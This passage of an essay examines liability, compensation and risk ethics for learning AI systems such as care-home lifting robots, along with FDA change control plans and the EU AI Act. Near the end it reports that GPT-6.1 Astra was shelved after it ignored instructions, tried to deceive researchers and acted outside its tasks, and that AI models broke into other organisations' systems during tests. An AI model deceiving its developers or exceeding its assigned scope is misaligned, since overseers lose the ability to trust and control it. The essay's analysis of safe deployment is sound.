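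Weil also considers disasters too large for any company to pay for. If a thousand deaths would bankrupt a developer, it has no more money to lose from a million. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages to smaller accidents that come from the same kind of failure, even without malice. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a system has a one in a million chance each year of causing a disaster that does €1 trillion of damage, and that it causes ten minor accidents a year that show the same fault. The expected cost of the disaster is €1 million a year, so courts would add €100,000 in punitive damages for each minor accident.

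Nobody knows whether the probability is really one in a million. If it were one in ten thousand, the extra damages should be €10 million per accident. Weil's strict liability requires knowing only that the activity is very dangerous, but his punitive damages require estimating the risk of an event that has never happened. Even a rough estimate might be better than the zero that courts now implicitly use, but two honest experts could easily give a jury estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

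Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties are pushing to hold the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable.

### Karnow's doubt

Curtis Karnow, a Californian judge, doubted that strict liability would solve the problem. In *The Application of Traditional Tort Theory to Embodied Machine Intelligence*, written in the 2010s about robots that didn't yet exist, he argued that foreseeability is central to both strict liability and negligence. A truly autonomous robot, which works out its own ways of reaching its goals, will do things that nobody can foresee, so neither theory is likely to be enough to hold its seller liable.

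He is right that foreseeability is hard to get rid of. American law counts a product's design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, which is very close to negligence. Even the oldest forms of strict liability are limited to certain risks. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because blasting is considered extraordinarily dangerous for its flying rock and shaking ground, not for frightening animals. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent that a tannery had spilled over many years seeped into a borehole more than a mile away. English law has a strict rule for dangerous things that escape from a person's land, but the House of Lords held that it covers only foreseeable types of damage,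 and nobody could have foreseen this type at the time of the spills.

But none of these rules requires anyone to foresee the particular instance. The mill would have had to pay for a window broken by a rock whose path no one could have predicted. Karnow's conclusion follows only if an autonomous robot's harms are unforeseeable in kind, and its autonomy doesn't make them so. A robot that invents its own way of lifting people may use a method no one expected, but the ways it can harm them, such as dropping, squeezing, pulling or frightening them, are still limited. His doubt has more force for software agents, which can do harm in many more ways than a motorized arm can.

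### Would it price out useful machines?

Critics of strict liability usually object that it penalises useful machines. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 over whether to revive a separate directive on AI liability, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, adding, "We call it cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, thought the Greens and Socialists were living on another planet if they wanted more regulation.

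The charger isn't a very good comparison, because safe chargers are easy to make and the alternative to a lifting robot may be worse. On the figures used earlier, a robot causes one €40,000 injury in 200,000 lifts, or 20 cents of harm per lift. Suppose human carers injure people twice as often, but only a quarter of those injuries lead to a successful negligence claim. Carers then do 40 cents of harm per lift, and their employers pay for 10 cents of it. If the robot's maker has to pay for all the harm the robot does, the robot carries twice the liability even though it is safer.

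That distortion is real but small here. If a carer earns €18 an hour and a lift takes five minutes, the lift costs €1.50 in wages, and an extra 10 cents of liability is unlikely to change whether a care home buys a robot. If a remedy is needed, the obvious one is to make employers pay for more of the injuries their carers cause. Exempting robots from this liability would also correct the comparison, but it would leave more injured people without compensation.

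Strict liability also has an advantage over negligence when an injury may result from too little training. A court can tell whether a maker left out a €300 force limiter, but not whether another month of training would have been worthwhile. Strict liability gives the maker a reason to find out, because the maker pays for every injury. Victims also don't have to prove that more training would have prevented their injuries.

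The objection is stronger for software that finds tumours. The damages for a missed cancer can be enormous, although the disease does the damage, and much of the benefit of finding cancers goes to patients, not the company. If the company had to pay for every miss, it might withdraw software that misses half as many cancers as doctors do. The Directive doesn't go that far, since it requires a defect, and nobody is clearly entitled to expect software that never misses. But courts must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed in that purpose. The recitals give smoke alarms as an example, and a patient's lawyer will argue that cancer software is another. The company's best defence would be to compare its miss rate with that of good doctors, which is the kind of statistic Matthias thought useless.

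Small makers may find liability harder to bear than large ones, because they can't rely on averages. A company with ten robots will usually have no injuries in a year, but one serious injury may ruin it. Januschewsky, who is about to let others test an email app he built with an AI coding tool, thinks the Directive will matter more than the EU's AI Act to tiny Austrian firms like his. Insurance can turn a small chance of ruin into a regular premium if insurers can roughly estimate the injury rate.

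### A fund for claims that nobody can win

Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi raise a concern similar to Karnow's in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2021). They argue that existing liability law can't cope with unforeseeable harms, and that uncertainty about how courts will rule makes investing in AI needlessly risky. They propose guarantee schemes like those in finance, where banks pay into a fund that compensates customers if a bank fails. The AI industry would pay at least part of the cost, and the money would go to people whose claims are extremely hard or impossible to win in court.

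The new Directive allows something similar. Where victims get nothing because nobody is liable, or because the company has gone bankrupt, member states may set up compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

A fund can pay Tom without deciding whether anybody could have foreseen his accident. Its managers do need to predict roughly how many claims there will be, or it will run out of money, and they have to decide how to divide the cost among makers. If every maker paid the same €1,460 a year per robot, a maker that halved its injuries would still pay the same amount. If each maker's payments depended on its own injury record, it would have nearly as much reason to be careful as under strict liability, but somebody would have to count the injuries and work out whose machine caused them. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's scheme would probably work best alongside liability, for the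 cases that liability misses.

Tom might find a cheque from a fund unsatisfying if he also wanted the makers to answer to him, as Kiener thinks they should even when they weren't at fault. But in much of Europe, a fund may be the only source of compensation for the residents who lost the use of their legs, because the state-of-knowledge defence protects makers from liability for this kind of injury. A fund could pay the residents as soon as somebody had worked out that the robots had caused their injury.

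## Deciding whether to deploy: acceptable risk and limits on learning

A maker that expects its robots to cause 36 injuries a year can set aside money for the victims before it sells any, but it still has to decide whether to sell them. Compensation makes an injury easier to bear, but paying a stranger after breaking their arm doesn't make it right to have broken it.

Suppose each resident uses a robot twice a day, so that a thousand robots serve 10,000 people. At the invented rate of one injury in 200,000 lifts, each resident has about a 1 in 270 chance of being injured this year. Many would accept that risk to be able to get out of a chair when they want. When the maker is deciding whether to release the robot, it is considering 10,000 people who each face a small risk. By the end of the year, about 36 of them will have been injured, and it will be much harder to tell those people that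 the risk was small.

### Adding up, or asking each person

Cost-benefit analysis supports release if the total expected benefits for everybody exceed the total expected harms. Learned Hand's formula applies much the same test to a single precaution. If human carers injure people twice as often as the robots do, the robots prevent about 36 injuries a year and easily pass the cost-benefit test.

The total doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose instead that the carers never hurt anybody, and that each robot saves its care home €2,000 a year in wages. A thousand robots then save €2 million and do €1.46 million of harm, so they still pass a cost-benefit test, although the residents suffer all the injuries and the owners keep all the money. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* treats this as a general flaw in cost-benefit analysis, because a large enough advantage to one person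 can always justify a disadvantage to another. The approach also makes no moral distinction between taking a risk yourself and imposing the same risk on someone else.

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, avoid this by not adding up different people's complaints. They compare complaints one at a time and ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. In their view, a thousand owners who each lose €2,000 don't outweigh one man with wrenched shoulders. But contractualists have to decide whether to measure a person's complaint before or after anyone knows who will get hurt.

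Frick, in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), judges a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, a view called ex ante contractualism. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick concludes that we may choose the second, even though about a thousand children will die, because a parent who thought only about her own child could reasonably prefer it. By the same reasoning, a maker may release a robot that gives each resident better prospects than a human carer would, but not one that only saves the owner money.

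Tom was harmed by a risk that had been in his interest, and he might ask whether he is owed anything. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of a permitted risk should get any compensation, since it assesses their complaints before the outcome is known, when those complaints were weak. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the view has other implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should look at outcomes instead.

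A further problem with ex ante contractualism, especially awkward for learning systems, is that a maker could make its product more acceptable by not finding out whom it endangers. Suppose that 36 of the 10,000 residents signal in a way that the robot is bound to misread. Those 36 are almost certain to get hurt and the others are safe, but the maker doesn't know who the 36 are, so as far as it can tell, everybody has a 1 in 270 chance of an injury. Ex ante contractualism would forbid the maker to lift the 36 with the robot if it ran a test that identified them, but allows it to lift everyone if it never runs the test.

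Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to weaken a complaint only when the objective risk is low, not when we merely don't know who is in danger. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who doesn't know whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because it isn't. The 36 residents, by contrast, are in far greater danger than anybody thinks, so Steuwer's view would give them a strong complaint. A frozen model that always does the same thing with the same input may well put some people in the same position. But a maker can't apply the view without knowing how much of its uncertainty is real chance and how much is ignorance.

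Under ex post contractualism, the maker has to weigh the complaint of the person who ends up injured, here Tom. If, without the robot, residents would only have to wait a little longer to stand up, Tom's complaint is stronger than anyone else's and the maker shouldn't release the robot. If, without the robot, carers would wrench people's shoulders just as badly, the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and the maker can break the tie by choosing the option with fewer injuries.

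Ex post contractualism seems to rule out delivery vans, because vans will kill somebody this year and nobody would lose as much by having to collect their own parcels. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view as a live option, but accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities that most people think are fine.

### A fair share of the risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, two drivers endanger each other every time they pass, but both benefit from being able to use the road.

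The lifting robot meets this condition if it helps residents get up sooner or more safely, and if the maker doesn't try out early versions only in the cheapest homes. The robot that saves wages fails the condition because the people at risk get nothing from it. Hansson's condition also covers bystanders. Naibel Benavides Leon, who died beside a parked car in Key Largo, got no benefit from the driver's use of Autopilot. The risk to her could have been part of a fair system only if such cars made the roads safer for bystanders.

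A maker can make this condition easier to meet by describing the system more broadly. Lifting robots may be bad for residents, but the maker could count them as part of "modern medical technology", which is good for nearly everyone. The benefits of penicillin would then help to justify a badly tested robot. It seems best to define the system in terms of the people who face this particular risk, and to ask whether they would be worse off without it.

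Of the four approaches, Hansson's seems the most useful for deciding about a release, because it requires checking both whether people gain and whether the right people gain. It still needs the arithmetic, since you can't tell whether a robot works to a resident's advantage without some idea of how often it hurts people.

### When nobody knows the odds

An estimated injury rate may be wrong. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that experts have made mistakes before, so anyone who relies on their figures should allow for further mistakes. For non-experts, the possibility of expert error may make up most of the risk.

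It can easily change the answer. Suppose the maker's trials gave a rate of 1 in 200,000, but there is a 1% chance that somebody designed the trials badly and the true rate is a hundred times higher, or 1 in 2,000. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

0.99 × 1/200,000 + 0.01 × 1/2,000 ≈ 1/100,000

which is the carers' rate. A one per cent doubt about the trials cancels the robot's whole advantage.

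| Approach | If nobody knows the odds | If the worst case is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Needs a guess, and the answer may depend entirely on it | One tiny, unreliable probability can outweigh everything else |
| Ex ante contractualism | Can't say what each person's prospects are | Treats many separate small risks like one shared risk |
| Ex post contractualism | Must either count every imaginable victim or bring the odds back in | Compares victims one at a time, so a million deaths give no stronger complaint than one |
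| Hansson's condition | Can still show that a risk is unfair, but not that it is worth running | Doesn't say how small the chance must be |

Some ways of judging acceptable risk can't account for catastrophes, even when everybody knows the odds. Suppose two systems each have a million users. One gives every user an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them at once. In both cases, each user has the same chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is one. Ex ante contractualism therefore can't distinguish the two systems, and neither can a cost-benefit analysis that only counts deaths. But most people would worry much more about the second. The first will probably kill somebody fairly soon, and its makers can then learn from the death and fix the fault. With the second, there would be no warning, and there might be nobody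 left to compensate.

None of these approaches sets a numerical threshold below which an unknown or catastrophic risk is acceptable. But they give makers good reasons to expose few people at first, to prefer risking harms they can remedy, and to learn the odds before going further.

### Six ways to limit the damage

Engineers have several means of doing this. They work on different sources of unpredictability, so a maker usually needs more than one.

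| Measure | Where it helps most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the system before release | Learning in operation | Inputs nobody anticipated |
| Limiting what it may learn or do | Opaque parameters, unanticipated inputs and learning | Harms that no simple limit can block, such as bad advice |
| Releasing it in stages | Unanticipated inputs and interaction with people | Rare harms and slow ones |
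| Monitoring it in use | Learning in operation and changing conditions | Harm done before anyone notices |
| Rolling it back to an earlier version | Learning in operation | Faults that the earlier version also had |
| Stopping it | Every source | Whatever people lose by not having it |

Freezing a system keeps the tested version in use, provided that the maker freezes its saved memories as well as its parameters. But the conditions in which it is used can still change. A frozen model that reads scans may perform worse as hospitals buy new scanners and see different patients. Engineers can also fix the random draws in a language model's output, which makes its failures easier to reproduce but doesn't make them less frequent.

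A limit on force, or on what an agent may do without permission, is the most direct way to close what Hindriks and Veluwenkamp call a control gap. Limits can also apply to learning. For example, the maker could let a robot adjust its speed to each resident within a narrow range, but never let it learn to exceed a certain force.

Staged release limits the harm if the maker has misjudged the risk. Suppose the maker puts 20 robots into care homes for three months, during which they perform 36,000 lifts. If the true injury rate is 1 in 10,000, these robots will injure about four people. A thousand robots would injure about 180 in the same time. If the trial produces no injuries, a rate as high as 1 in 10,000 becomes implausible. But three months is much too short to find out whether residents are losing leg strength, and a small trial offers little protection against a fault that is catastrophic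 the first time it appears.

A maker needs both monitoring, to tell when a robot has got worse, and rollback, to return it to an earlier saved version. Rollback can't undo an injury the robot has already caused, and it erases anything useful the robot has learned about its residents since that version was saved.

Stopping the use of a system is often the hardest safety measure to carry out, though it sounds like the safest. A care home that has let half its carers go still has to get its residents out of bed the morning after it switches its robots off. A maker that wants to keep this option has to plan for it before release, perhaps by requiring customers to keep enough staff to manage without the robots for a week.

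### Changes that a regulator has approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed scheme for letting approved machines change. Normally, the manufacturer of a medical device needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would make learning in operation nearly impossible, because the manufacturer would have to stop and apply before each such change. In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

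The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The December 2024 edition describes each part at length.

1. **What may change.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It has to state whether software or people will make each change, how often, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. For automatic changes, the guidance suggests setting boundaries on how far an update may go. The device must keep its intended use.
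2. **How the maker will test each change.** The maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data away from the training process. If a change fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and drops the change.
3. **What the changes could do.** The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how one might affect another, and what they add up to.

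The tests compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it. If a maker only had to show that each update was at most one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the device ten points worse without failing a test.

Before making any significant change after authorisation, the maker checks whether the plan covers it and whether the plan's method has been followed. If so, the maker documents the change and goes ahead. Otherwise, the maker will probably need to submit a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but a device generally violates federal law if its maker departs from an authorised plan, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

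In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still catches nearly as many real emergencies as before. A retrained version that meets these conditions can go straight into use. In a second example, the maker finds that its retrained model can also predict emergencies before they start. The plan didn't cover this, so the maker has to apply again before it can advertise the new ability. The scheme applies the same caution to unexpected improvements as to unexpected problems, which is sensible because doctors would use the software differently if they thought it could predict emergencies.

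In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The change is in its plan, but the maker had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so it also has to apply again.

If the lifting robot came under this scheme, the FDA could authorise a range of speeds for each resident without knowing which speed any robot would learn. It would be approving a kind of change instead of each instance, so the maker would have to describe that kind narrowly. A description such as "the robot will adapt to its residents" would also cover a robot that learned to pull too hard, and no test could show that every such adaptation was safe. The FDA therefore insists on specific, testable changes, and it warns that most changes to what a device is for would be hard to assess in advance.

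A plan's tests can also detect only what they measure, so they would miss the weakening of residents' legs if nobody had thought to measure it. The guidance partly allows for such gaps because it includes questions about how the maker will watch for unknown risks after each update and whether it has criteria for rolling an update back.

The scheme suits devices with one well-defined job. It's harder to see how a maker could list the possible changes to a chatbot that answers any medical question. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper sorts these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A regulator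 can judge both without predicting any particular output.

### Learning under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for the systems it calls high-risk. Under Article 43, a provider that substantially modifies such a system must put it through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The provider can't predict exactly what the system will learn, so the rule's effect depends largely on how broadly the provider may describe those changes. The Act is less specific about this than the FDA's guidance. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews a change control plan before the device goes on sale.

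Article 15 contains one of the few legal rules aimed at a particular way in which learning goes wrong. It deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the inputs it later learns from. Suppose a robot pulls slightly too hard and the resident tenses up. If the robot treats the tension as a request for more help, it will pull harder next time, and the resident will tense up more. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

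The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. According to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, monitoring should help providers deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including malfunctions that lead to death or serious damage to health. A wrenched shoulder might not be serious enough, so the provider would need to keep its own count of lesser injuries.

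These rules don't bind the makers of high-risk systems yet. An amending law of 8 July 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Act's own list of uses |
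| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

The delay was partly due to unfinished technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The amending law also changes the EU's Machinery Regulation, which may matter more to the maker of a lifting robot than the AI Act does.

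Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is doubtful whether a test meant to take place in a sealed environment counts as real-world testing. The AI models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests of that sort, so rules that apply only from release may come too late to prevent such incidents.

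### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

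OpenAI declined to sell the model because it had misbehaved in certain ways in tests, though OpenAI couldn't have known which customer it would deceive, or about what. OpenAI based the decision on a risk profile, and nobody seems to have thought that it needed to predict a particular deception for the decision to be reasonable.

GPT-6.1 Astra's main improvement made its faults more harmful. According to Gangwar, people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. If a model oversteps in one task in a hundred, a person watching it can catch most of the mistakes, but the same rate does more damage when people trust the model to work alone. The risk of deploying a system therefore depends on how people will use it as well as on how it behaves.

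The decision also had relatively few drawbacks for anyone except OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since earlier that month, so customers still had a good model to use while they went without the improvement. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The case is therefore a poor guide to harder ones, in which people have nothing else to use. OpenAI also set the standard itself and decided whether the model had met it. A company under more pressure from its competitors could lower its standard, and outsiders might find it hard to tell.

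### What waiting costs

Withholding a useful machine can hurt people too. In its comments to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to tools that improve diagnosis and bring care to places that lack it. The Chamber represents companies that want to sell such tools, but its argument is still good. If robots cause half as many injuries as carers, leaving a thousand robots unused for a year would result in about 36 more injured residents.

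These residents are easy to overlook. Tom knows that a robot hurt him, but a woman whose carer wrenched her shoulder while a regulator was deciding whether to approve the robot will never know that it might have spared her the injury. Regulators and makers can therefore expect far more criticism for releasing a machine that hurts people than for delaying one that would have helped them.

The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a short trial. Suppose carers injure someone once in 100,000 lifts, and the maker isn't sure whether its robots do so once in 200,000 lifts or once in 10,000. The maker can release a thousand robots now, or try 20 of them for three months first. A thousand robots would do 1.8 million lifts in that time.

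| True injury rate | Injuries in three months with 1,000 robots | With carers doing the same lifts | Effect of releasing all the robots now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 9 | 18 | 9 fewer injuries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 18 | 162 more injuries |

Waiting is the better choice if the chance of the bad rate is above about 5%, because a 5% chance of 162 extra injuries roughly balances a 95% chance of preventing nine. A maker with a new kind of machine can rarely be 95% sure of its injury rate before anyone has used it. A maker whose machines have already done several million lifts in similar homes could be that sure, and then the trial would do more harm than good.

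The balance shifts toward delay if the machine might do something irreversible on a very large scale, because a maker can end a delay at any time but can't undo a catastrophe. Delay still does harm, and for software that might find thousands of cancers the harm could be great. But a maker doesn't have to release all of a system's abilities at once. A hospital can use software that reads scans without also giving it the power to change patients' treatment or rewrite its own code.

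A trial should also be able to end the delay before deployment. If the maker thought there was a 10% chance of the bad rate, three months without an injury would reduce that to less than 0.5%. After that, each further three months of delay would mean about nine more shoulder injuries, and a regulator that wants another trial should be able to explain what it would learn that justifies them.
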